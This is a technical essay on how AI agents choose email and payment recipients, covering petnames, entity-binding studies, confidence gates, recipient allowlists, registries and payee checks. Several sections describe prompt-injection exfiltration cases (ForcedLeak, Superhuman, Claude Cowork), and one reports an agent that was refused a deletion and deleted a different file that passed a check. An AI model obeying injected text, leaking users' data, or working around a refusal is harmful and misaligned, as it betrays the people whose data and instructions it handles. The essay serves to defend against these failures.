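Security engineers worked out the difference between naming someone and typing their address long before language models. Zooko's triangle is the conjecture that no single name can be global, secure and memorable at once. Domain names are global and memorable, but phishing shows that they are not secure. A petname system gets all three properties by using several names together, according to a summary of a paper by Marc Stiegler, then a visiting researcher at HP Labs, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Petnames* (2006). Petnames grew out of a project called Electric Communities, and Zooko's claims about naming later won them a place among financial cryptographers. According to Financial Cryptography's blog notice *Marc Stiegler* (2005), they had spread mostly by word of mouth until Stiegler wrote an introduction to them.

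The web page *Pet Names* defines the scheme's three elements. A key is global and nobody can forge it, but people can't remember it. A nickname is what the key's owner calls themselves. It is memorable, but anyone else can use it too. A petname is a private name that one person gives to a key. Within a given application, petnames and keys match one to one. People use only the petname, and the software finds the key.

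In the accounts example, the email address serves as the key and `marsh_buyer` as the petname. "Alex Marsh", at the bottom of an incoming email, is a nickname that anybody can type, and the writer of the notice can't acquire the petname by signing as Marsh. *Pet Names* requires the software to show the petname wherever it refers to the key, so Ruth's confirmation screen would show the company's own label for Marsh, not the name from the latest email. HP's *Petname Tool*, which labelled websites in the browser, showed "untrusted" when the user had stored no name for a site. A mail agent could mark an email from an address with no contact entry in the same way, whatever name it was signed with.

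The comparison fails in two ways. First, an email address is a poor key, because whoever gains control of the mailbox or its domain receives the mail, and *Pet Names* warns that the system is no stronger than its keys. Second, petnames belong to the person who uses them. *Petnames*, a later paper, points out that a smartphone's contact list already comes close to a petname system, and the phone's owner names those contacts. In the accounts assistant, the operator named the contacts. Ruth has never seen `marsh_buyer`. She says "Alex", which fits two entries, so the model has to work out which one she means.

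### The wrong Alex

Every address in the contact list is correct and approved, so the identifier design leaves the model free to choose `brandt_auditor` when Ruth meant Marsh. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied this error directly. An entity is whatever the action applies to, such as a person, document or calendar event. With t as the tool the agent chose, t* as the correct tool, ê as the chosen entity and e* as the intended one, they define a failure as

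1[t = t* ∧ ê ≠ e*]

which equals 1 when the tool is right and the target is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Their own first example is a request to email Alex.

The study used 60 tasks set in simulated email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Most contained plausible decoys, such as people with the same name or several versions of a document. Five models attempted each task under each of six methods, for 1,800 runs in all, or 300 per method. The models were two from Amazon's Nova family, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

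Two of the six methods had a gate, which allowed an action only if the evidence clearly favoured one entity. One of these also filtered the tools and made the model record its evidence for each choice. The other four methods had no gate. In the direct method, the model just produced a tool call. Two methods first narrowed the set of tools, either to those similar in meaning to the request or to those needed for the next step. The last retrieved matching entities and showed them to the model.

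| Method | Correct action | Correct action, or a question when one was needed | Right tool, wrong entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Tools filtered by meaning | 75.0% | 75.7% | 24.0% |
| Tools filtered by next step | 74.3% | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| Entities retrieved first | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Gate with tool filter and recorded evidence | 26.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |

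No run used the wrong tool, so a test that checked only tool choice would have given every method a perfect score. The most important result for a contact list is that showing the model the retrieved candidates left the error rate at 26.0%, the same as without them.

When entities shared a name, all four ungated methods picked the wrong one in 20% of runs, sometimes emailing the wrong Alex. When the right calendar event depended on dates or recency, they chose the wrong one in 90 to 100% of runs. They made no errors on unambiguous requests, document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

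The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because the ungated methods were not allowed to ask questions. They had to name a concrete target even in deliberately ambiguous tasks, where any target counted as an error. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that the same models might have made fewer mistakes under a prompt that invited questions. They also say that the rates describe their constructed tasks and don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong.

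The gate reached 0% but gave up many correct actions, as we can work out from the table. For both gated methods, the first two columns of figures differ by 8.3 percentage points, or 25 runs, which is five models on five truly ambiguous tasks where asking was right. The other 55 tasks each had one recoverable answer, which makes 275 runs per method. The direct method got 222 of these right. The confidence gate got 95 right and ended the other 180, about 65%, without acting. Compared with the direct method, it prevented 78 wrong actions and gave up 127 correct ones.

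Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gates never asked needlessly, but that result covers only tasks with a single plausible candidate. A question about a task with decoys didn't count as needless, even when the data pointed to one answer.

Still, a question is better than a failure. The study had no users to answer and each run ended when the agent asked, so nobody knows how many of those 180 tasks one reply would have completed. Ruth could answer "Marsh" in a few seconds, but she might mind the fortieth question that day and start answering without reading.

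### A minimum score and a minimum lead

The gate's rule has two parts. For each reference in the request, such as "Alex", the system gives every candidate a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. The best candidate passes if its score exceeds a threshold τ and its lead over the runner-up exceeds a margin δ:

s(best) > τ  and  s(best) − s(second) > δ

The threshold stops the agent from acting on a weak match just because no other candidate comes close. The margin stops it from acting when two candidates both fit well. If a match fails either test, the agent asks, and it should describe the candidates by what distinguishes them, as in "Alex Marsh, the buyer, or Alex Brandt, the auditor?"

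Suppose the operator sets τ at 0.70 and δ at 0.20. The scores below are invented, and Ruth means Marsh in every row.

| Ruth's request | Marsh | Brandt | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "send Alex the June statement" | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 | Asks, because the lead is too small |
| "send Alex Marsh the June statement" | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 | Sends to Marsh |
| "send Alex the usual" | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Asks, because the best score is too low |
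| "send Alex the June statement", in audit week | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.28 | Sends to Brandt |

In the last row, a mailbox full of messages from the auditor has raised Brandt's score, and the mistake passes the rule by a wide margin. The rule depends on accurate scores. In the experiment, these came from structured prompts asking the model to compare the candidates, with no separately calibrated system, so the model was in effect grading its own choice. Text in the mailbox that influences the choice can also influence the scores. The gate is therefore useful against honest confusion but weak against an attacker.

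Ordinary code can do part of the job without scores by counting the contacts that match the name Ruth typed and stopping if there is more than one. The application has to give the code Ruth's own words, because the model may already have expanded "Alex" to "Alex Brandt" in its call. The check would ask which Alex she means every time, even when the answer is obvious.

A narrower tool can remove the question altogether:

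```
send_statement(customer_id, month)
  code adds:  to = billing contact on file for customer_id
  code adds:  attachment = that customer's statement for the month
```

Brandt is not a customer, so the tool can't send to Brandt. The tool also determines which statement to attach. That is a second reference in Ruth's sentence, and it could be wrong even if the "to" field is correct. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count a request with several references as a failure if any one of them is wrong. Here the address and the statement come from one record, so a customer's statement can't go to a different customer. The model can still choose the wrong customer, but then that customer receives their own statement, which is a much smaller mistake. If Ruth does want to send the statement to the auditor, she needs another tool.

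### Stale addresses and shared mailboxes

If the operator's record is out of date, a message can go astray even when the model chooses the right contact. If Marsh's notice was genuine, `marsh_buyer` leads to a mailbox that nobody reads or that Marsh's successor has inherited. A confidence gate doesn't help, because the agent has identified the right person. Suresh Babu and Indukuri list stale records among the features of real systems missing from their test environment.

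The petname literature offers a partial remedy. HP's Petname Tool was designed to let websites replace their keys without breaking the names that users had given them. Similarly, the identifier `marsh_buyer` should stay the same when the buyer's address changes. Someone with authority over the contact list edits one record, and every agent that uses the identifier picks up the change. If the address were typed separately into ten agents, someone would have to remember to make all ten edits. If each contact also recorded when it was last confirmed, the code could hold messages to contacts that nobody had checked for, say, a year.

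When an operator approves a shared mailbox such as finance-team@example.com as a fixed destination, the address may stay correct while the people who can read it change. Another agent may be reading it too. For a payroll file or details of a customer's debts, a better fixed contact is a named person's mailbox or a group whose membership someone controls.

Shared mailboxes also receive messages their owners don't expect. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that support inboxes receive password-reset messages, account verification codes and billing receipts, which an agent watching the inbox can read. An operator who connects a reply-only agent to such a mailbox should therefore restrict which messages it can open as well as whom it can answer.

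### Operator mistakes and the Maester test

Fixing contacts in advance moves responsibility for addresses from the model to the operator, who also makes mistakes. A typing error in a hard-coded address misdirects every message the agent sends to that contact. Because the error is the same each time, the operator can detect it by sending one test message and checking that the intended recipient received it.

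Microsoft's security researchers describe ten configuration mistakes that they see repeatedly in real organisations, several of which affect recipients. People add email actions for testing or notifications and never restrict the recipient field. Agents keep running after their owners have left the company, often with outdated logic, so an address that was right when the owner set it may keep receiving messages with nobody responsible for it. A published agent that no one uses can still receive requests. In the researchers' opening example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to a customer database and does not require a login. That agent has more than half of the ten problems.

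Automated checks can find some of these agents. Maester is a set of tests for the security settings of Microsoft's business products. Its *AI agents should not send email with AI-controlled inputs* describes a high-severity test that addresses email tools whose recipient, subject or body can be influenced by AI-generated content. It recommends removing email tools from agents that don't need them and restricting the remaining tools to a fixed list of recipients. This is somewhat stricter than Microsoft's guidance, which also accepts approved domains.

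The code of Maester's *Test-MtAIAgentEmailExfiltration* is cruder than its description. It searches each Copilot Studio agent's tool details for seven strings, among them "SendMail", "Send an email" and "Outlook", and fails any agent with a match. It doesn't check how the operator filled in the inputs, so an agent that follows the recommended fix and hard-codes the recipient fails just like one that lets the model enter any address. An agent that only reads an Outlook calendar would probably fail too, while one that sends mail through a tool whose details contain none of the strings would pass.

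Microsoft's sample query for the same risk has the opposite problem, because it misses agents it should flag. Microsoft advises operators to hard-code the recipient where feasible, but the query flags only agents whose email action has no operator-set inputs at all. It correctly leaves out an agent with a fixed recipient, but it also leaves out one whose operator fixed only the subject line and let the model choose the recipient, which is the case the advice is meant to prevent. Microsoft has since replaced the table of agent records the query ran on, though it maintains a set of ready-made queries for the new table.

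The Maester test gives an operator a rough inventory of agents that may be able to send email, and the query picks out those with no restrictions. For the other agents in the inventory, someone has to open the configuration and see where the value in the To field comes from.

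## Recipient allowlists

Fixed contacts suit an agent with a handful of regular destinations. A company with several hundred customers can't put them all in a menu for the model, so many operators leave the "to" field open and compare whatever the model writes with an allowlist. Code at the enforcement point sends the message only if every address is on the list. In outline:

```
for each address in to, cc, bcc and reply_to:
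  a = canonical form of the address  (refuse if it isn't exactly one address)
  if a is not on the address list, and its domain is not on the domain list:
    log the refusal and send nothing
send to the canonical addresses
```

The loop includes "reply_to" because a model that can set that field can choose where the recipient's answer goes. Most of the procedure's failures come from what the operator puts on the list or from how the code reads an address.

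### How broad an entry should be

An entry for example.org would let the accounts assistant write to everyone at Marsh's company, including people who join next year. That helps when Marsh is on holiday and a colleague asks for the statement, but it is too broad if only the buyer should see the statement. An entry for alex.marsh@example.org allows only that address, but someone has to replace it when Marsh changes jobs.

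Nylas, which sells developers an interface for sending and reading email, recommends domain entries as the default. According to its documentation, most agents in production need only one or two domains, the company's own and the customer's. Stilla, which makes an AI assistant for workplaces, lets administrators combine domain and address entries, and a rule for an exact address overrides a rule for its domain. An operator could therefore allow example.org but exclude its general enquiries mailbox.

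An allowlist entry for a whole domain is safe only if one organisation controls who gets an address there. Anyone can open an account with a public mail provider, so a customer who uses one needs an entry for their specific address.

The closest equivalent to a domain in a chat service is a workspace, which belongs to one company. Allowlisting a workspace can let messages reach people outside that company, because some services let two companies share a channel. Stilla's agents need a person's approval before each message they post in Slack channels that are open to another organisation. An operator can avoid the problem by listing individual channels by identifier and leaving out the shared ones.

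Some agents shouldn't have a static allowlist, such as a sales agent that writes to any prospect, because the list would constantly block their messages. For such agents, Nylas suggests dropping the domain check and relying on a volume cap, human approval and alerts about unusual recipients.

### Reducing an address to canonical form

People and models write the same address in several ways, so the code has to convert each address to one form before comparing it. It should first parse the field as an email address and discard the display name, because `"Alex Marsh" <alex.marsh@example.org>` and the bare address reach the same mailbox. Then it should remove surrounding spaces and put the domain in lower case. Converting a domain with accented or non-Latin letters to the ASCII form that the domain name system uses for lookups also exposes a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to a Latin one.

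Code should normalize the part before the "@" more cautiously. The mail standard treats it as case-sensitive, but hardly any server does, so lower-casing it rarely causes trouble. Dots and "+" tags are riskier to remove, because some providers deliver alex.marsh+june@example.org to alex.marsh@example.org, while others treat them as separate mailboxes. Unless the operator knows the provider's rule, the code should keep dots and tags and treat the two as different addresses.

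The comparison has to test for equality. Checking whether an address ends in "example.org" also accepts notexample.org, which anyone might register, and checking whether it contains "example.org" also accepts example.org.billing.example. If the operator wants to allow subdomains, the code should compare whole labels (the parts between the dots).

Nylas's sample code follows most of this procedure. It gathers the recipients from all three fields, strips spaces, lower-cases each address, takes the text after the last "@", and refuses the entire message if that domain isn't on the list. Two details need fixing before anyone copies it. If an "email" value contained two comma-separated addresses, the code would check only the second one's domain and, if it's on the list, approve both. The mail service might reject such a string, but the check shouldn't depend on that. The code also checks a cleaned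 copy of each address but sends the original, so the service receives a string that was never compared with the list. Sending the cleaned copy instead would fix this.

### Eight recipients against a small list

Suppose the accounts assistant has a list with three entries: the domain example.com, for colleagues, and the addresses alex.marsh@example.org and alex.brandt@example.net. The code requires exact matches and does not allow subdomains.

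| Recipient in the tool call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Alex.Marsh@Example.ORG`, with a space after it | Allow | The canonical form is on the list |
| `ruth@mail.example.com` | Refuse | A subdomain is a different domain |
| `alex.marsh@example.org.example` | Refuse | The lookalike domain only begins like Marsh's |
| `"alex.marsh@example.org" <am@billing.example>` | Refuse | The listed address is only the display name |
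| `am@billing.example, ruth@example.com` in a single value | Refuse | The value holds two addresses |
| To Marsh's listed address, with a blind copy to `copies@billing.example` | Refuse | One recipient fails, so nobody gets the message |
| `month-end@example.com`, a group that includes two people at an outside payroll firm | Allow | The group's own address is at example.com |
| `alex.brandt@example.net`, when Ruth meant Marsh | Allow | Brandt is an approved contact |

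Refusing the whole message is better than dropping the blind-copied address and sending the message to Marsh alone, because an unexpected recipient is a sign that something has influenced the model, and the text may be wrong too. Stilla also judges each recipient separately, so that "an injected extra recipient cannot borrow permission from an approved one."

More careful string comparison wouldn't stop the group address from passing, because it doesn't check who the group's members are. If the company runs the group, the code can look up its members in the company's directory and check each of them. It can't do that for a list that another organisation runs, so an outside mailing list should need its own allowlist entry or a person's approval.

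The company can add a second check closer to the mail server, in case part of the application bypasses the first. Nylas says its outbound rules apply to every recipient, including blind copies and addresses in the SMTP envelope, and that its platform refuses a matching message before it reaches the mail provider. These rules cover all of a developer's agents, and the documented example blocks named domains. Nylas directs developers to use their own code for an allowlist specific to one agent.

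### Refusing by default and logging the refusal

An allowlist should block every recipient not on it, including when the list is empty or its database doesn't respond. If code treats a failed lookup as "no restriction", the agent can message anyone during an outage.

A task can continue even if the agent can't send an email. Stilla turns a proposed email into a change that waits for review. If no rule covers an outside address, the agent can't send the email, but a person can accept it. An email to the new address for Marsh in the change-of-address notice would therefore wait for review, which is appropriate because the address may be genuine.

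The log should let someone work out later why the code refused a message. For each message, Nylas's platform records the normalised recipients, the rules that matched and whether it blocked the send. Nylas also advises developers to keep their own log of the incoming message that triggered the agent, the recipient, the result of each check and the outcome. That log should include refusals as well as sends. Ten refused messages to billing.example in one morning might mean that a customer has really moved, or that somebody is trying to redirect the company's mail, and the incoming messages would help to tell which.

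### Who may edit the list

The agent must not be able to change the allowlist, because it could then add any recipient. A hostile email would need to trigger two tool calls instead of one, first to add the address and then to send to it. Developers rarely provide an `add_to_allowlist` tool, but an agent may have the same power indirectly. The code may read the list from a spreadsheet that the agent can edit, or from an address book where the agent saves new contacts. A coding agent may have write access to its own settings file.

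A list that code builds from past activity has a similar weakness, because outsiders can add to that activity. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, give the example of a rule that allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, which an outsider can join by sending the account a small unsolicited payment. They recommend adding conditions to such rules, such as the direction of the payment or confirmation by the user.

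Stilla's administrators set policy for the organisation and for groups of users. An agent's policy and its user's policy must both allow an action, so nobody can loosen a user's limits by configuring a permissive agent. However, if a user belongs to several groups with settings for the same policy layer, the most permissive setting applies. An administrator who relaxes one group's settings for a project may therefore widen what its members' agents can do elsewhere.

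Nylas keeps lists separate from the rules that use them, so staff who aren't engineers can update a list without touching a rule. This makes lists more likely to stay current, but it also means that the clerk who reads the change-of-address notice may be able to add billing.example right away, in good faith. It is sensible for one person to request a new outside entry and another to approve it, after confirming the address with a contact whose details were already on file.

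Each entry should also have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. After that date, the code refuses the address until the owner renews the entry. Without an expiry date, unneeded entries tend to stay, because they cause no errors that would prompt anyone to review them.

### ForcedLeak and the domain that lapsed

In 2025, Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, showed that an old allowlist entry can be dangerous. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted the company's full write-up on a forum. The write-up concerns Agentforce, the platform Salesforce's customers use to run agents over their sales records. The channel was a web request, not an email, and the allowlist set which web domains could supply images for a page.

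Salesforce offers a web form that lets members of the public register as sales leads. Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked Agentforce to look at the lead and answer its questions, the agent also followed the researchers' instructions. It collected the email addresses of other leads and wrote them into the URL of an image. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the server named in the URL.

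Salesforce's content security policy, which limits the domains a browser may load a page's images from, would have blocked an unknown server. But the policy still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5, which gave the researchers' server a trusted address. They reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

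Salesforce regained the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). This is another allowlist, so someone will need to check that Salesforce or its partners still own the addresses on it.

Email carries the same risk. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can set up a mail server and receive everything sent to the old addresses. Suppose Marsh's company changed its name and let example.org expire. The accounts assistant would keep sending statements there, the domain's new owner would receive them, and the log would record normal deliveries to an approved contact. If the domain had no mail server for a while, bounced messages might reveal the change, but only if somebody read them. Before renewing an allowlist entry, the entry's owner should check that the domain's registration is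 current and that the customer still uses it.

### One domain, many customers

Salesforce's image list also contained `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.cloudinary.com`, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain. Noma bought an expired domain for its demonstration and didn't need them, but entries like these pose a problem that renewing a registration doesn't solve. Both domains belong to trustworthy companies that host files for customers, some of whom aren't trustworthy.

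For example, the AI assistant in the email program Superhuman could display images, and Superhuman's content security policy allowed them to load from docs.google.com. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how text hidden in an email got the assistant to put data from the user's mailbox into the web address of a Google Form that the attacker had made on that domain. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, explains that such a form stores data that arrives in a request for its address, so an attempt to load an "image" from there was enough to submit the data. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail, but the form received content from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

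PromptArmor found the same weakness in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could reach only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own API. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes an attack in which the agent used the attacker's API key to upload the user's files to that API. The files went to the attacker's account at Anthropic, a company the user had good reason to trust.

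For a service like this, the entry has to name the account as well as the domain. One way to enforce this is to keep credentials away from the agent and send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that removes any key in the request and attaches the company's own. The upload would then go to the company's account even if the agent had found another key. For a shared form or document, the code would have to check who owns it, and if the service offers no way to find out, the domain shouldn't be on the list.

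### Lists that depend on what the agent has read

An ordinary allowlist permits or blocks each address regardless of what the message contains. If Brandt is on the accounts assistant's list, the assistant can send Brandt either a meeting time or details of a customer's debts. A stricter design determines the permitted recipients from the data the agent has handled so far.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe such a system. Each source of data has a set of people who may read it. The software keeps a running set R for the task, and when the agent reads something whose permitted readers are D, it replaces R with the people in both sets:

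R_new = R ∩ D

A message may go out only if all its recipients, S, are in the current set, that is, if S ⊆ R.

In one test task, a user asks the agent to combine project codes from two confidential files about a merger, one from personnel and one from finance. The agent is to email the result to the chief financial officer and copy the controller, who runs the company's accounting. Suppose the chief financial officer and the head of personnel may read the first file, and the chief financial officer and the controller may read the second. Only the chief financial officer may read both, so the software allows that email and refuses the copy to the controller. The user asked for both recipients by address. A domain list would have let both messages through, because the recipients are colleagues at the same domain.

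In Ruth's case, if only the finance team and Marsh may read the June statement, the data-dependent list stops the assistant from sending it to Brandt, even though Brandt is an approved contact. But a company may well clear its auditor to read every customer's statement, and then the check would pass and the assistant would send the statement to the wrong Alex.

The software has to apply the new set before the call runs, because some tools read and send in one step, like the `send_statement` tool that attaches a customer's statement. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so R still contains outsiders and S ⊆ R holds. A check at that point would approve the email, and the ledger's restriction would take effect only after the ledger had been sent. Their system instead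 takes the ledger's readers from the tool's declaration, computes R ∩ D first, and refuses the call before reading anything because the lawyer isn't in that set.

The drawback is that R never grows. R ∩ D is never larger than R, so further reading cannot make a refused recipient acceptable. An agent that opens one personnel file could not then send the routine all-staff notice. Kravchenko and colleagues offer several ways around this. The agent can open the file in a separate branch of the task, which returns only a value in a fixed format, such as a yes or no or a choice from a list. Software can remove the restricted details. An authority, human or automatic, can also approve one exact message. That approval covers a single call and leaves R unchanged, which is a good rule for ordinary allowlists too. When Ruth agrees to send one message to a new address, her answer shouldn't add the address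 to the list.

In tests of the system on 20 simulated office tasks, with three models and ten runs of each task per model, none of the 600 runs ended in a successful attack, and the agents completed 535 of them (89%). With permissive settings, the same kind of agent finished about as many tasks, but attacks succeeded in at least 30% of its runs. Task completion depended heavily on giving agents ways to continue after a refusal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate was 88%, but it fell to 56.5% without separate branches and to 35% when the software no longer suggested how to resolve a refusal.

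Kravchenko and colleagues designed these 20 tasks to test their own mechanisms, so the figures are weak evidence about other offices. The method also depends on correct records of who may read each file. Many companies have shared folders that everybody can open, and the check would allow data from those folders to go to any colleague. The system can look up a group's current members in a directory, which would catch the two members of month-end@example.com who are outside payroll. If the system can't establish who may read a piece of data, it refuses to send it.

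### Turning a written policy into checks

Many companies already have policy documents with rules about recipients, such as "pay only known suppliers." Yu, Kim and Choi built NOMOS to turn such documents into code. A program splits the document into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to conditions from a fixed vocabulary and to the tools it should govern. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work with the agent's tools. When the agent runs, these rules allow or refuse each tool call without using a model. They rely only on facts from tool results and the user's words, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user has agreed.

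Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page banking policy for AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. The policy allowed payments only to recipients whom the account holder had identified in the conversation or who were already in the transaction history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the policy, and none succeeded with it.

NOMOS was compared with Progent, a system in which a model writes a new set of permissions for each request. Attacks succeeded against Progent in 16 runs, all of them in tasks where the user hadn't given the recipient's account, as in "pay the bill, like last month." Requests like that, or "send Alex the June statement", don't contain enough information to build an allowlist. NOMOS stopped those attacks because the company's policy applied however the user phrased the request. It also refused one legitimate payment, to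 an account number that appeared only in the user's bill.

The recipient check failed for a more mundane reason when Yu and colleagues moved to simulated travel and office work. The rule was meant to block an email if its recipient was unknown, but it looked for a field called `recipient`, and the email tool in both settings called that field `recipients`. With no `recipient` field to read, the condition came out false, so every email passed and the output showed no error. In the office tasks, this mismatch left five of the six pairings of a rule with a tool inactive, and attacks succeeded in 7.7% of runs, compared with 7.3% with no rules.

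Comparing the field names was enough to find the fault. Yu and colleagues added a check that compares them after compilation and, where it finds a mismatch, substitutes a broader condition that can read the field. They replayed the 41 office runs in which an attack had succeeded, and in every run the repaired rules refused a call that the attacker wanted. They also suggest that it is safer to write such rules as "block unless the recipient is known", which refuses the message when the field is missing, than as "block if the recipient is unknown", which lets it through. An operator who tests only with ordinary messages would see no difference between the two.

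A second problem was that the code checked whether the user had named something by searching for its identifier in the user's text. In one run, after the rules refused the deletion the user wanted, the agent deleted file 1 instead. The check passed because "1" appeared in the user's text as the number of a list item. Short identifiers for chat channels or contacts could match by accident in the same way, and a refused agent may look for a substitute that passes. After a refusal, the code should stop or ask the user before it accepts a different recipient.

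The repaired rules also blocked more legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agent's success rate fell from 87.5% to 65% on office tasks and from 90.5% to 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Slack tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent has found in other people's messages, and the rules treated those targets the same as an attacker's. A list limited to targets the user has named would block little legitimate work for an agent that pays bills to known suppliers, but it may be unusable for an agent whose job is to pass on what it finds.

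### Approved recipients who shouldn't get the message

An allowlist can't detect a permitted but wrong recipient, because it only checks whether the address is on the list. In 8 of the 288 banking runs with NOMOS, the agent followed a hostile instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone already in the account's history, so the rule allowed it. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, with payments totalling $41,250. $40,000 of that went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The attacker got none of the money, but the account holder would still have had to ask for it back.

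An allowlist also doesn't stop an agent from sending a permitted recipient information they shouldn't have. In one of the travel runs, the user asked the agent to email a certain address, and a hostile text got it to include the user's passport and credit card numbers. The written policy forbade sending such details only to addresses the user hadn't named, so it didn't cover this email. A data-dependent list might have stopped the email if someone had recorded who may see the card numbers. Even that would not help if the agent sent an approved customer a convincing false invoice, as in the attacks on victims' own contacts that Wu and colleagues tested, because the harm is in the text.

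An allowlist does not limit how many messages an agent sends, so a faulty agent can send Marsh the same statement four hundred times. Nylas suggests a starting limit of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, which would at least stop the repeats early. The payments to known payees are harder to stop. Yu and colleagues say that stopping them would require a rule tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, and they have not tested one.

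## Registries of people, payees and agents

An allowlist entry for alex.marsh@example.org records that the accounts assistant may write to that address, but not whose mailbox it is, who checked, or what happens when that person moves. A registry covers these because its keeper verifies the tie between a name and an address, key or endpoint, and updates it when it changes. A company's staff directory is the most familiar kind. Banks now run similar checks on account numbers, and researchers have proposed registries for AI agents.

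### From registration to revocation

Registration records a claim. When a colleague joins Ruth's company, the personnel department asks for a mailbox and a directory entry. When a customer's buyer changes, a clerk types in whatever the customer sent. At this point the company knows only that somebody made the claim.

Verification is the keeper's check of the claim, and its value depends on the method. The IT department created the colleague's mailbox, so it knows who has it. To verify Alex Marsh's new address, the company needs a channel that predates the change, such as the phone number already on the customer's file. Many websites verify an address by sending it a code and asking for the code back, but this proves only that the person making the claim can read that mailbox. Whoever wrote the change-of-address notice would pass that test for alex.marsh@billing.example, whether or not they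 are Marsh.

During a task, the code looks up "Alex" and should get back every matching record, here those of both Marsh and Brandt, each with its own identifier. If the code has authenticated the directory server, the answer proves what the keeper currently has on file, though the keeper may have made a mistake.

Pinning means storing the chosen record's identifier and exact address where the model can't change them. This stops a later search result, or a new entry with the same name, from replacing that record, but it adds no evidence that the record is the right one.

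Refreshing means looking up the same identifier again after a set time. If the address has changed, Marsh may have moved or somebody may have tampered with the record. The code should hold the message until it has a record of who verified the change and how.

Revocation withdraws a registry entry, for example when Marsh stops working for the customer. It protects only software that checks the entry's status before sending. Otherwise, an agent that pinned the address on Monday will still use it on Friday. The check should be able to stop the message but not to supply another address.

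### Asking the payee's bank

A bank transfer goes to the account number, whatever name the payer types, so someone who copies the number from a false invoice can enter the right supplier's name and still pay a stranger. In August 2019 the UK's payments regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce a name check called Confirmation of Payee. The European Union's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory for payment providers in the euro area on 9 October 2025. Providers in other member states have until 9 July 2027.

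Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that when a payer starts a transfer, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account, and the payee's bank returns one of four answers. In effect, each bank keeps a registry of its own customers and answers queries about it. The evidence comes from the bank that opened the account, which is much more likely to know who holds it than the sender of an invoice is.

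| Answer | What the payer learns | A sensible rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name and the account belong together | Continue to the other checks |
| Close match | The name the bank has for that account | Show the user both names and wait |
| No match | The money may go to someone else | Stop |
| Verification not possible | Nothing about the account's holder | Stop, as after any failed lookup |

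The last column is a suggestion for agents, since the banking rules assume a person reads the answer. Under the European Union's regulation on instant transfers, the payer's provider must run the check before it lets the payer authorise the payment, and may not charge for it. The payer may go ahead whatever the answer, and the money then goes to the account number entered. A provider that met its obligations isn't liable if that number was wrong, but if the payer's provider skipped the check and the payment went astray as a result, it must refund the payer. When an agent makes the payment, the model can ignore a warning just as a person can, so code outside the model has to act on it.

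Two other provisions are relevant to software that prepares payments. If a payment initiation company, which places orders on a customer's behalf, supplies the account number or name itself, it must make sure that the information is correct. An agent that fills in the recipient is in a similar position, though the rule covers only those companies. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a package. A company whose agent prepares such packages should find out whether its finance department has opted out.

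### What payee checks have achieved

In the UK, over 320 organisations offer the check, which covers more than 99% of Faster Payments (the UK's system for immediate transfers), according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. It also reports that banks complete over 2 million checks a day. Pay.UK, which runs the service, reports in *Shaping payments in Australia* that claims to recover money sent to an incorrect account have fallen by 59% as a share of Faster Payments since the 2020 launch. This is good evidence that the check reduces honest mistakes, though it is the operator's own comparison over time, with no control group.

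The evidence on fraud is weaker. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reports "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of some scams in which a victim is tricked into making a transfer. It also reports some evidence that less fraudulent money was reaching accounts at participating firms. Fraud kept rising at firms outside the scheme, and the regulator ordered about 400 more firms to join. Fraud could likewise keep rising among recipients outside a message registry if the agent treats unlisted recipients as acceptable.

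Public bodies in Scotland can run the check separately from any payment. Green and Abbott (2025), in *ScotPayments*, count 15,578 checks by eight organisations since the launch there. In 2025 about 10% came back as "no match", and in 12% of those, or a little over 1% of all checks, the account didn't exist. Green and Abbott estimate that roughly 5% of all checks should lead to a fraud investigation. One organisation that checks all new details had no returned payments from August to December 2024.

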